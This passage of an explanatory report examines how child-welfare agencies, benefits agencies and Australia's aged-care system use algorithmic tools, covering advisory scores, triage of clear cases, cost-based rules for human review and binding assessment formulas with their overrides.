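In practice, the county has made the score hard to question by not letting parents or their lawyers see it. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, recalled that a judge once demanded a family's score and the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Dalton also worried that parents who knew about the scores might avoid services they needed. Officials in Larimer County, Colorado, who were testing a similar tool, planned to share scores because they thought it unethical not to.

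Allegheny also hides the score from the investigator and every later caseworker so that it can't influence their view of the family. This is a sensible way to keep advice about one decision from affecting the next. But it means that the caseworker who visits the parents can't tell them what part the score played in the decision to investigate, and the screener, who could tell them more, doesn't visit.

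### Where Allegheny's advice becomes a default

For most reports the Allegheny tool really is advisory. At both ends of the scale, however, the software preselects the decision. DHS described the rules in April 2024, in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*:

| Report | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18–20, with a child under 16 in the household | "High-risk protocol", without a number | Investigate |
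| Score of 1–12, with all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without a number | Dismiss |
| All others | The score, on a scale from green to red | None |

In 2019 the high-risk rule covered 24% of reports and the low-risk rule covered 4%. The county widened the low-risk rule later that year, so probably more than a quarter of reports now come with a default. The top three scores cover only 15% of children, but each household's result depends on its highest-scoring child.

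Vaithianathan and colleagues call these defaults "nudges". To dismiss a high-risk report, a supervisor has to override the default and, under the 2019 rules, justify the override in writing. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, a screener can choose to investigate a low-risk report without a supervisor's approval. The county has made it easier to order a needless investigation than to dismiss a high-risk report. That is defensible if missing a child in danger is the worse mistake, but the county's managers made this choice, and screeners can't set it aside.

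In the tool's early years, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the high-risk defaults, so the tool is far from binding. But some screeners told Kawakami's group that they felt pressure to follow it or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Governing AI Systems*, note that a hurried caseworker is among the people least likely to change a default. They want social workers to have jobs in which they help choose the defaults, because a caseworker who first sees a tool on her screen is too late to help choose them.

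The county's description of the tool as support for professional judgement therefore fits the middle scores much better than the extremes, where the stakes are highest. A tool can also shift from advising to deciding without any formal rule. One British interviewee described care assessments in which built-in software turns the social worker's answers into an indicative budget, which then becomes the basis for what the person gets.

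The tool was still in use in 2026. That October, Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it as meant to "support, not replace" professional judgement. The page doesn't identify the version in use. The third version, in use since July 2019, was the newest in April 2024, yet the county's research page still describes only the first two. The main page also calls the score an estimate of "harm" within two years, while the 2024 account specifies court-ordered removal. A parent who reads the website can't tell which version or cut-offs apply to her family.

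### Decisions that should never lack a person

Perron and colleagues say agencies should never let AI determine child placements, decide benefit eligibility or make clinical diagnoses without meaningful human oversight, because this would "violate core social work ethics".

The case for leaving the decision to caseworkers is very strong in child placement. The decision depends on facts that people learn by talking to the child and the relatives, and a wrong removal does harm that no later correction can undo. In Pennsylvania, a judge has to order the removal anyway. Software could still make suggestions. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reports that Indiana has begun a three-year federal pilot of an algorithm to match foster children with families. A caseworker could weigh the algorithm's proposals like any other advice.

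Benefit eligibility is a much broader category, and the rule seems too strict for it. A clerk would have to approve every Dutch child benefit payment, adding little except delay when the birth register already contains all the relevant facts. The ban also fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper, which argues that the risk of an AI tool depends on the task and the setting. A refusal that leaves somebody without rent money needs human review far more than a routine grant does.

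Supporters of advisory tools respond to the complaint that human decisions are slow by proposing to automate paperwork instead. Perron's group sorts 50,000 case notes in 48 hours on a local computer, while a person taking two minutes per note would need more than 1,600 hours. The British interviewees wanted software to find suitable local services, and two wanted automatic transcription, which one thought would save hours every week. Such tools would give caseworkers more time for difficult decisions, but claimants with simple cases would still have to wait for a caseworker to open their files.

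## The view that routine cases should be automated and the rest reviewed

Many benefits agencies think a claimant shouldn't have to wait for a caseworker when the records already settle her claim. They favour triage, in which software decides the clear cases at once and caseworkers handle the harder ones. Finland's Kela says it automates a decision only when the matter is "completely indisputable". Medicaid is the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The National Association of Medicaid Directors' *Ex Parte Explained* makes the usual argument that if software renews the simple cases, Medicaid staff can concentrate on complicated ones, such as applications for care at home.

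A supporter of triage can accept that caseworkers judge most cases better than software does and still want to automate the obvious claims, because confirming them takes time that caseworkers could spend on harder cases.

### How software sorts the cases

The simplest method is a rule check. Programmers list the conditions that make a case clear, for instance that the claimant's income appears in the tax register, that it hasn't changed since last month and that no document is missing. The software decides the case if every condition holds and otherwise puts it in a queue for a caseworker. Kela uses fixed rules of this kind and no machine learning in its automated decisions.

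A statistical model can sort by confidence instead. It estimates the probability that each claimant is eligible, and the agency sets a threshold of, say, 95%. The software then decides only the cases where the estimate is at least 95% or at most 5%. Raising the threshold reduces the software's mistakes but lengthens the queue for human review. The method depends on good calibration, meaning that about 95% of claimants with an estimate of 95% are eligible. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out that developers rarely check calibration, and that even an accurate model can be badly calibrated.

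Computer scientists call this selective prediction, because the model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the research to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and refusals to answer. But selective prediction depends only on how unsure the software is, and a caseworker may be no better at the cases where the software is unsure. In a newer approach, learning to defer, developers also use records of people's decisions to train the software to predict where a person is likely to do better. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag worked out a sound way to train such a system.

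Suppose software is wrong about 15% of self-employed claimants and caseworkers are wrong about 5%, while for claimants with foreign pensions the rates are 20% and 19%. Selective prediction would send the claimants with foreign pensions to a caseworker first, because the software is wrong about them most often, but the caseworker would make only one fewer error per hundred cases. A system that had learned to defer would send the self-employed claimants first, because the caseworker would make ten fewer errors per hundred cases.

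People can also set rules in advance for which cases the software may decide. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules for when to trust a model that detects toxic comments. These rules increased the share of flagged comments that were actually toxic. The combination also beat keyword rules without a model, but only when the model's training data came from the same online community. An agency that buys a model trained on another city's claimants should probably not expect it to improve on rules alone.

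A medical experiment suggests how much triage can reduce errors. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) used photographs of the back of the eye, which show whether diabetes has damaged it. Doctors misjudged roughly 5.5% of the photographs, and an algorithm that judged all of them misjudged about 4%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs and far more than average on a small group. When the researchers left some photographs to the algorithm and had more doctors look at each of the others, the error rate fell to about 3.5%.

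Part of that gain came from freeing doctors' time, so an agency that cuts its staff once software takes over the easy cases will lose that part. Raghu and colleagues could also count errors precisely, because they had a set of agreed diagnoses to compare against. Welfare agencies seldom have an equivalent.

### When review is worth its cost

An agency can decide which cases to review by comparing two costs. Let C be the harm of one wrong decision and r the cost of having a caseworker review one case. Let p_m be the machine's error rate and p_h the person's, with p_m the larger. If the software decides alone, the expected cost of a case is p_m × C. If a caseworker decides, it is r + p_h × C. Review is therefore worthwhile when

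r + p_h × C < p_m × C

and rearranging this gives

C > r / (p_m − p_h)

Suppose review costs €20 a case and cuts errors from 15 to 6 per 100 cases. The agency then pays €2,000 per 100 cases to prevent nine errors, or about €222 for each error prevented. It should pay for review if an error does more than €222 of harm.

A hypothetical agency has 10,000 claims. Reviewing a claim costs €20, and each error causes €500 of harm. In the 7,000 clear cases, the software gets 2% wrong and a caseworker gets 1% wrong. In the 3,000 unclear cases, the software gets 15% wrong and a caseworker gets 6% wrong.

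| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Cost of review | Harm from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 590 | €0 | €295,000 | €295,000 |
| Caseworkers review everything | 250 | €200,000 | €125,000 | €325,000 |
| Triage | 320 | €60,000 | €160,000 | €220,000 |

Triage costs the least, although it leaves 70 more wrong decisions than full review. To prevent those errors, caseworkers would have to review 7,000 more claims at a cost of €140,000, or €2,000 per error, which is four times the cost of the harm each error does.

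Once an error does more than €2,000 of harm, even the clear cases, which the software almost always gets right, deserve a caseworker's review. At €5,000 per error, triage costs €1.66 million and full review €1.45 million. Two or three months without rent support could easily do that much damage to a family.

Unlike this rule, selective prediction does not account for caseworkers' mistakes. If caseworkers never made any, p_h would be zero, and the agency should review every case in which the software's chance of error exceeds r / C, which is 4% here. A fixed confidence threshold would then make sense. Because caseworkers do make mistakes, the agency should review a case only when the software's chance of error exceeds the caseworker's by more than 4 percentage points.

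An agency can work out r from its payroll, though it should add the harm that waiting does to the claimant. The error rates are harder to find. Experienced staff could re-examine a random sample of files from scratch, but they may disagree about the right answer. C is partly a value judgement, and some people mind a machine's mistake more than a person's. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the weight given to machine errors by a chosen factor. Even with a large factor, they still left some photographs to the algorithm, because there were many on which it made no errors.

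### Software may grant, but only a person may refuse

So far, all mistakes have been treated as equally harmful. Suppose instead that a wrongful payment does €500 of harm and a wrongful refusal does €5,000. At the error rates for clear cases, the €2,000 threshold lies between these two figures, so the agency should let software make the clear grants and have a caseworker check the clear refusals. This is the argument for one-sided automation, in which software may grant a claim but only a person may refuse it. Such a system is also less exposed to laws that restrict automated refusals.

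The written rules for Medicaid renewal follow this pattern. States run the programme under federal rules and must regularly check that each member is still eligible. CMS, the federal agency in charge, sets out the steps in *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance Program Requirements* (2025). A state must first try an ex parte renewal, which means renewing the member's cover from reliable data, such as wage records, without asking her for anything. If the data are missing, or suggest that she is no longer eligible or should get a smaller benefit, the state must send her a form. For members whose eligibility depends on taxable income, the state must fill in what it already knows and allow at least 30 days for a reply.

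According to the National Association of Medicaid Directors, states renewed about 30% of members this way in April 2023, when they began rechecking everyone after a pause during the pandemic, and over 55% by the time they finished. A caseworker may do some of the checking by hand. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025) reports that systems in 29 states did more than half of these renewals automatically. Automation is much less common for new applications. Close to half of the states either could not decide them automatically within a day or did so for fewer than one in ten.

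In practice, software still ends people's cover. Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, found that 44 states had systems that automatically close a case if no renewal information arrives by the deadline. Nobody has judged the member ineligible, and she may have moved and never received the form, or returned it to an office that hasn't opened it yet. To avoid closing cases when the form has been returned, 38 states flag returned forms from every channel, up from 33 a year earlier. A rule that only a person may refuse a benefit does little good if the agency treats a missing reply as a reason to stop it.

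The number of clear cases also depends on which records the law lets the software use. Until June 2025, temporary waivers let states renew Medicaid using other evidence, such as eligibility for food aid. California and New Hampshire did not continue most of these arrangements. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026) reports that within one quarter, the automatic renewal rate fell from 78.0% to 35.7% in California and from 74.4% to 26.8% in New Hampshire. In California, the share of members who kept their coverage at renewal fell from 90.8% to 69.2%. Among those who lost coverage, the share who lost it over paperwork rose from 65.2% to 82.4%. Many of these people were probably still eligible.

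Trelleborg, a Swedish city of 40,000, gave its software more power. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation* described the system in 2020. People applying for financial aid first met a caseworker and then had to reapply every month. If they reapplied online, software compared their income and expenses with the previous month's and with records from seven agencies. If their situation had changed significantly, it passed the application to a caseworker. Otherwise it approved or rejected the application itself, often in less than a minute instead of two days. The software decided about a third of reapplications. Slides by Schlyter (2018), who presented the programme for the city, show that it did 63–79% of the calculations each month but made only 26–37% of the decisions and payments. These figures are old, and Trelleborg may have changed the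 system since.

Other agencies also stop short of banning automated refusals. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision-Making Standard*, which the ministry reviewed in 2026, covers automatic renewals of unemployment benefit when the claimant meets all criteria. Before it automates a decision, the ministry must check that claimants will not lose their correct entitlement. People who challenge an automated refusal get a human reviewer, who may look beyond the automated step. In Finland, Kela's *Automatiskt avslag på utkomststödsfaktura och beslut vid uteblivet vårdbesök* (2026) provides for automatic refusals of some invoices that people submit for social assistance. A refusal can be as indisputable as a grant, for example if the agency has already paid the same invoice. If reviewing a case cost €20 and prevented only one error per thousand cases, an error would have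 to do at least €20,000 of harm to justify the reviews.

The strictest wording comes from humanitarian aid, where Nowak (2026) proposes in *AllotNet* that software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". AllotNet is a prototype that ranks households for help. Nowak tested it on a simulated population and has not trained it on real data, so nobody yet knows how the rule would work in the field.

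A ban on automatic rejections also gives weak protection when money is short. If an aid agency can help 300 of 1,000 households and its staff start at the top of a ranked list, the household in 900th place gets nothing, even though nobody has rejected it. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used phone data to rank households and missed 53% of the eligible ones in rural areas. A ban would not have moved those households up the list. The ban works much better for a benefit such as Medicaid, which everybody who qualifies has a right to receive.

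### Sorting is itself a decision

Critics of triage object that whoever designs the sorting rule decides who gets a caseworker. Binns and Veale (2021) examined this problem in *Is That Your Final Decision?* under European data protection law, which restricts solely automated decisions that have serious effects. They point out that a process may have substantial human involvement overall while one group of people gets none. In Trelleborg, caseworkers decided two in three reapplications, but this didn't help anyone the software had wrongly refused.

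An automated step early in the process can also rule out an outcome before any person sees the case. American children lost health cover this way in 2023. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *State Response Due Today on Ex Parte Noncompliance Issue Impacting Kids Coverage* (2023) explains that if one member of a family failed the automatic check, some states' systems renewed nobody in the family. The law required states to check each person separately. Children can qualify at higher incomes than their parents, so the state often had data showing that a child was still eligible, but the child lost cover if the family didn't return a renewal form. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) reported that the problem affected nearly 500,000 people in 30 states.

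It is hard to say whether the state "decided" about such a child when the parent failed the check, when the form went out or when the deadline passed. Binns and Veale also ask whether the law should judge a system by the worst it could do or by what it did to the person concerned. They doubt that courts and regulators will find clear and consistent answers for many real systems. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed their article for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, thought the law's focus on the last step was perhaps the most serious problem, because earlier automated steps shape the choices of whoever takes the last one.

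A neutral threshold can also treat groups differently. Sargeant and colleagues explain that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, partly because they have less data on them. A recently arrived refugee with few records would often fall below a 95% threshold and have to wait for review, while a neighbour with the same income would get an answer at once. She might benefit from a caseworker's attention, or she might only wait longer. Sargeant and colleagues studied consumer credit and predictions of reoffending under British law, and concluded that such a two-track process risks unlawful discrimination. They would rather show a human decision-maker every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. But a person would then have to decide every case, so the agency would lose the time that triage saves.

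Agencies could at least publish their sorting rules and compare waiting times between groups, but publishing the rules may not be enough. After a court ordered Trelleborg to release its source code, a journalist received 136,000 lines of rules, some of them apparently out of use. The chief economist of a social workers' union said having the code changed nothing, because without an explanation from the city the system was still a black box.

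### Errors that never reach a caseworker

In the invented agency, triage leaves 140 wrong decisions among the clear cases, and no caseworker opens any of those files. Complaints may reveal underpayments, but claimants who get too much have no reason to complain. The model's confidence is a poor safeguard because it can be high even when the model is wrong, especially about people unlike those in its training data or when, as with Mrs Novak, the decisive fact is missing from its records.

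Social workers in the Swedish town of Kungsbacka raised a similar worry. When the town adopted Trelleborg's model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, even though it had not yet fully automated any decisions. They feared that staff would no longer see the whole picture of a person's life and might miss a child who needed help. A reapplication with unchanged income may be a clear case under a benefits rule and still come from a family in trouble. The cost rule would count the decision in such a case as correct, since it is based only on whether the payment was right.

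A random check of clear cases would find some of these errors. Having caseworkers review 350 of the 7,000 would cost €7,000, and the sample would contain about seven mistakes by the software. A sample that size is large enough to show a jump in the error rate to 10%, which would mean 35 mistakes, but too small to tell 2% from 3%. The National Association of Medicaid Directors says states need ways to audit their automatic renewals. It also concedes that researchers have not yet established whether automation makes eligibility decisions more accurate.

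### Caseworkers left with the hard cases

Triage also changes the caseworker's job. Staff who see only the exceptions lose practice, like Bainbridge's plant operators. Huynh's *Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making* (2025), a master's thesis on welfare staff in Estonia and Denmark, reviews research that also casts doubt on the promised time savings. Staff had to monitor the software and step in when it failed, duties that staff in Sweden often had not expected. The work left to them could be dull, or too complicated and stressful.

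In the example, triage loses its whole advantage over full automation if tiredness raises caseworkers' error rate on unclear cases from 6% to 11%, or if hard cases take so long that a review costs €45 instead of €20. Mixing some ordinary cases into the queue would help staff keep their skills. The 350 files from the random check could serve this purpose and would make up about a tenth of the caseworkers' files.

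Huynh's interviews suggest that staff would accept triage more readily for benefits than for social services. Those who handled benefits mostly welcomed automation and were open to more of it, as long as people kept oversight. Those who provided social services wanted software only to assist them. One interviewee who worked in both areas explained that many benefit decisions "rely on strict and recurring criteria like income or residence", while social services require individual assessment.

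Triage gives caseworkers more time for people only if managers use the hours it saves for that purpose. The OECD's *New ways of providing social support through process automation* describes Trelleborg's result as less administration and more time for core services. Schlyter's slides show that 450 people left social assistance for work or study in 2017, up from 369 in 2016, while payments fell by 11%. But the city reorganised its staff when it introduced the software, and the slides compare only two years in one place. Lower payments could also mean that some people wrongly got less.

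The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families found that in the median US state, the share of Medicaid renewals still unprocessed at the end of the month rose from 4.3% in spring 2025 to 7.0% in early 2026. From January 2027, states must renew many adults every six months instead of every twelve and check whether they meet new work requirements. States must still try to renew people using available data before sending them forms, but some states have no records of volunteering or study. If the share of renewals completed automatically fell from 78% to 36%, an agency with 100,000 renewals a month would have to send out 64,000 forms instead of 22,000, and its caseworkers would have to process every form that came back.

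## The view that the tool's result should bind

Triage leaves the hard cases to a caseworker's judgement. Some agencies want to limit that judgement too, by requiring the caseworker to apply a tool's result. Australia has decided older people's home care this way since November 2025, and its health department has had to defend the arrangement to senators, an ombudsman and its own assessors.

### Equal treatment, budgets and pressure

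Supporters of binding tools appeal mainly to fairness between applicants. If two widows have the same ailments and the same help at home, but one gets nine hours of care and the other fourteen because they met different assessors, the agency has treated one of them unfairly, and she will probably never find out.

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the Australian department, told a Senate hearing in 2026 that people with similar clinical needs had commonly received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports his figures for 2024–25, when assessors approved roughly 20–25% of home care packages at level four, the highest, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. The figures aren't adjusted for need, so some of the gap may reflect sicker populations, though they would have to be much sicker to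 explain all of it.

A binding formula also makes spending easier to forecast. Overrides tend to push costs up, because people complain about getting too few hours but not about getting too many. Pugh said that discretion had sometimes given people more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion that had built up unspent in the old packages. The unspent money is weak evidence of over-generous assessments, because people may also leave money unspent when their town has no carers or when they are saving it for a bad month.

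A binding result may also relieve pressure on the assessor. An assessor who can change the result may have to refuse a desperate daughter, or a care provider that would earn more from a larger package. With a binding result, she can honestly say that she can't change it, and families who argue well lose their advantage. But the pressure may move to the answers she enters, because a family that learns which answers raise the score will describe Mrs Novak's worst day instead of a typical one.

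### Formulas against experts

Supporters can also draw on seventy years of research in psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts who weighed the facts in their heads with formulas that combined them mechanically. He gathered about twenty studies on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would do well at college. In nearly all of them, the formula matched or beat the expert. Grove and Meehl (1996) later reviewed 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the expert was better in eight. The ties also favour the formula, since it is usually cheaper.

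One reason to make the tool's result binding is that experts disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in *Noise* (2021). They describe an insurance company whose underwriters set premiums for the same invented customers. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

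The book separates noise from bias. Suppose many assessors judge the same applicant. Bias is the distance between their average answer and the right one, and noise is the standard deviation of their answers. Then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If the assessors give one hour too little on average, with a standard deviation of three hours, their mean squared error is 1² + 3² = 10. A formula always gives the same result for the same answers, so it has no noise. It might be one hour out for an ordinary applicant, which is a squared error of 1. For Mrs Novak, who needs thirteen hours and gets nine, its squared error is 4² = 16, which is worse than the assessors' 10.

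In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 90 are ordinary and ten are like Mrs Novak. The formula's errors add up to 90 + 160 = 250, and the assessors' to 1,000. The formula's total is much lower, although it fails the ten people who most need somebody to notice them. If assessors overrode the formula in exactly those ten cases, the total would fall to 190. But each override in an ordinary case would add nine, so seven of them would more than cancel the gain.

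The case for removing overrides therefore depends on assessors being unable to pick out the right exceptions. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Meehl accepted that such cases exist, but he worried that experts would find them far too often. Only field data can show how selectively real caseworkers override a tool.

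The sum also gives an hour too many the same weight as an hour too few. If leaving Mrs Novak without enough help does far more harm than giving someone else an extra hour, assessors can make more needless overrides before overriding does more harm than good.

### A need is harder to check than a prediction

Researchers could compare experts and formulas because they eventually learned the outcome, such as whether a prisoner broke parole. But nobody observes how many hours of care Mrs Novak "really" needed. If she falls again, the cause may be too little help or bad luck. How much care she needs also depends partly on how much help a country owes its old people, which isn't a factual question.

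This makes the Australian formula hard to validate. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support each person would need. A formula built on such estimates can smooth out disagreements between experts, but if they all underestimate some need, such as night-time supervision, the formula will too. No studies show how well the integrated assessments predict people's use of services or their outcomes, according to the article.

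It also argues that each of the tool's 11 clinical instruments has its own error rate, and that these errors compound. But independent errors partly cancel when a formula adds them up. They do more damage where one wrong answer prevents the assessor from reaching a later test.

An assessor who visits the home may also know things the formula leaves out, whereas many of the psychological studies gave the experts and the formulas the same facts. But extra information doesn't always improve judgement. A meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included clinical interviews. The research gives an agency good reason to combine facts by formula, but it doesn't show that the formula includes all the facts or awards enough hours.

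### How Australia's tool sets a level of care

In 2021 a royal commission, the most formal kind of public inquiry in Australia, recommended a single assessment process for aged care. The health department developed the Integrated Assessment Tool for it. A small trial in 2022 used actors to play the older people, and a three-month live trial starting in April 2023 produced 22,002 assessments. The assessors work for outside organisations, which hold five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the national audit office's page *Aged care single assessment system*.

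An assessor visits the applicant, or phones in about 24% of cases, and fills in a long digital form. A complex assessment can last three hours. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* shows what she enters. For example, she can list up to ten health conditions, and she records whether the person can get to places beyond walking distance without help, with some help or not at all. She can also type notes. Some answers open further questions or one of the clinical instruments, which test abilities such as memory and mobility.

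The algorithm then works through three layers:

1. It identifies what the person is able to do.
2. It assesses how well her present help meets her needs.
3. It considers "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help.

The result is one of eight funding levels in the Support at Home programme, a lower tier of basic home support, or a finding that she is ineligible. A separate algorithm sets her priority, which affects how long she waits.

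The algorithm ignores the typed notes. If no question on the form captured the daughter's move abroad, an assessor could describe it in a note, which would help shape Mrs Novak's support plan but would not change her funding level. Julia Atkinson, another official, told the senators that feeding such notes into the algorithm was "not practical".

HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged care news site, reported that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing insists the process is rule-based and isn't artificial intelligence. The government did write much of it into law, in the Aged Care Rules 2025. But the department's *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of internal documents released under freedom of information law, includes an email explaining that the Rules cover only the first two layers. They leave out the regression equations behind the third, so a person couldn't calculate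 her own level from the Rules.

### The override that disappeared

In May 2025, a guide for assessors allowed them to accept or adjust the result. On 31 October, the day before Support at Home began, the department released a new manual that ruled out adjustments for ongoing home support. Officials prepared to phone the assessment organisations to tell them that the result "must be accepted by the assessor".

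The override button stayed in the software. Assessors may use it to recommend residential care or short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. If an assessor uses it to move someone from level 3 to level 4, the software prompts her for a reason. The department has said it will raise such overrides with her employer as part of managing the contract.

Senators were told at the hearing that the government had decided, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, to remove the power. If so, ministers had already made that decision when assessors were promised the power in the May 2025 guide. Asked who had made the decision, Pugh said only that it was "made by government".

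The department's talking points give a legal reason for the ban. Section 81-10 of the Rules prescribes the criteria for each level, and the department reads it as not allowing an assessor to choose a different level. This explains why assessors have to obey, but it doesn't justify the policy, because the government wrote the Rules. The department's other reason is consistency, meaning that people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding. The talking points also cite the 22,000 trial assessments as grounds for trusting the results.

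The trial is a weak basis for removing human judgement. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the data, said its remit did not include examining whether the system would perform "sufficiently well to remove the role of a human decision-maker". The consultancy thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding. Fewer than 3% of the trial assessments used the incontinence or depression scales, probably because few people met the conditions for using them, so the trial produced little data on those needs.

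Senator David Pocock asked what a human decision-maker was for if she couldn't change the decision. Atkinson replied that the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately. A spokesperson says in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input". That is true, since the formula can't run without the assessor's answers, but critics were complaining that she couldn't control the result. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, avoided the question on the radio by saying that "an algorithm is just a process".

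In *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, Davy argues that treating everyone the same isn't fair if the standard is hidden and some people's needs don't fit its categories. She also thinks the comparison with Robodebt, a scheme that sent welfare debt notices without a person examining each case, is inexact because an assessor still interviews the applicant. But the interview may be of little help to an applicant with an unusual need if the assessor understands the problem and can't act on it.

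### Complaints and retreats in 2026

An unhappy applicant has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Liao counts 989 such requests in about seven months in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, against 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606. Applicants withdrew 215 of these, and another 102 had no legal standing. Of the 224 decisions the department either upheld or changed, it changed 132, or 59%.

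People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, so the overall share of wrong results is surely much lower. A changed result may also reflect a corrected answer on the form rather than a fault in the formula. Reviews still changed many of the contested results. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Its members earn more from larger packages, but some of the examples may still be valid.

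Motor neurone disease cases became the best-known problem. The disease can disable a person within months, so an assessment of what they can do today is soon outdated. The tool repeatedly underestimated the urgency of these cases, and on 3 June the government created a priority pathway for people with the disease. Such a pathway works for a condition that officials can name in advance, but it doesn't help someone whose carer is about to leave.

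The government made several other changes, but the algorithm still determines the final result. Health minister Mark Butler announced a three-month review in early June, but Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, found that it covered only how the tool sets priority. The government also let delegates, the officials who sign off the decisions, send an assessment back once if they spotted an error. It later added an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding doesn't seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can change the information entered into the system, but the algorithm then recalculates the level.

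These measures can correct a wrong answer. They can't help when every answer is right and the formula is wrong about the person.

Opposition senator Anne Ruston proposed a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors use their clinical judgement to change the tool's result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. Aged Care Insite describes the new power as applying when the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. If assessors used it only in those cases, it would protect people from getting too little care but raise spending, which is one of the things the government wanted to avoid.

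The Senate passed the bill on 2 July, although the governing Labor Party voted against it. Rae promised a new step for contested decisions instead, as Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had begun an inquiry in April. At first it covered only the complaints, not the tool itself, a distinction that critics mocked in HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The report of 26 October went much further and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against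 the person's best interests.

The department answered that the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed the algorithm. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But the inquiry didn't test whether the clinical results were correct or measure how often they were wrong. It supported an override because an assessor who sees an error has no way to correct it, however common errors turn out to be.

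As of early December 2026, the tool's result still binds assessors. The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of how the tool sets both funding and priority is due to report in the first half of that year. A Senate committee's interim report also called for immediate legislation to allow overrides, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a short article on a health technology site. The article warns that an override would not fix the formula's faults. That is a good reason to repair the formula as well, but applicants given the wrong level of care need a correction sooner.

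### Disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, is moving towards a similar design. Software would generate a person's budget after an assessment of their support needs. Davy thinks this is closer to the aged care tool than Robodebt is, because the disability and aged care tools both convert an interview into scores and then into money, using weights the public could not see. The budgets would be binding only if planners could not change them.

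### Arkansas took the nurses' discretion away first

The US state of Arkansas tried a binding tool for home care almost ten years before Australia. State nurses used to assess disabled and older people on a Medicaid programme and set their weekly hours of care by professional judgement. From 2016 an algorithm sorted people into groups based on their answers to the nurses' questions, and each group had a set number of hours. The nurses could no longer adjust the result. The state argued that the new system was more objective than the nurses' varying judgements, and Australia later defended its own tool in a similar way.

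The journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the algorithm cut Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse couldn't explain the cut or reverse it. Lawyers for the recipients later found mistakes in the software, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy that gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The system treated like cases alike, so it repeated the mistake for everyone with the condition.

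The recipients won in court, though mainly on procedure. A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's letters did not properly explain the cuts. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the new system. In 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, struck down the rule behind the system because the state had not given the public proper notice. None of these rulings required a state to let nurses adjust an algorithm's result.

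A government that properly announces its formula could therefore bind its assessors to the result and still answer the objection that defeated Arkansas. Australia partly did this by putting the criteria for each level into published rules, but it left out the third layer's equations. The department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026, eleven months after the tool's results became binding. The Ombudsman said it was still unclear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result.

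## The view that institutions, not single reviewers, must hold control

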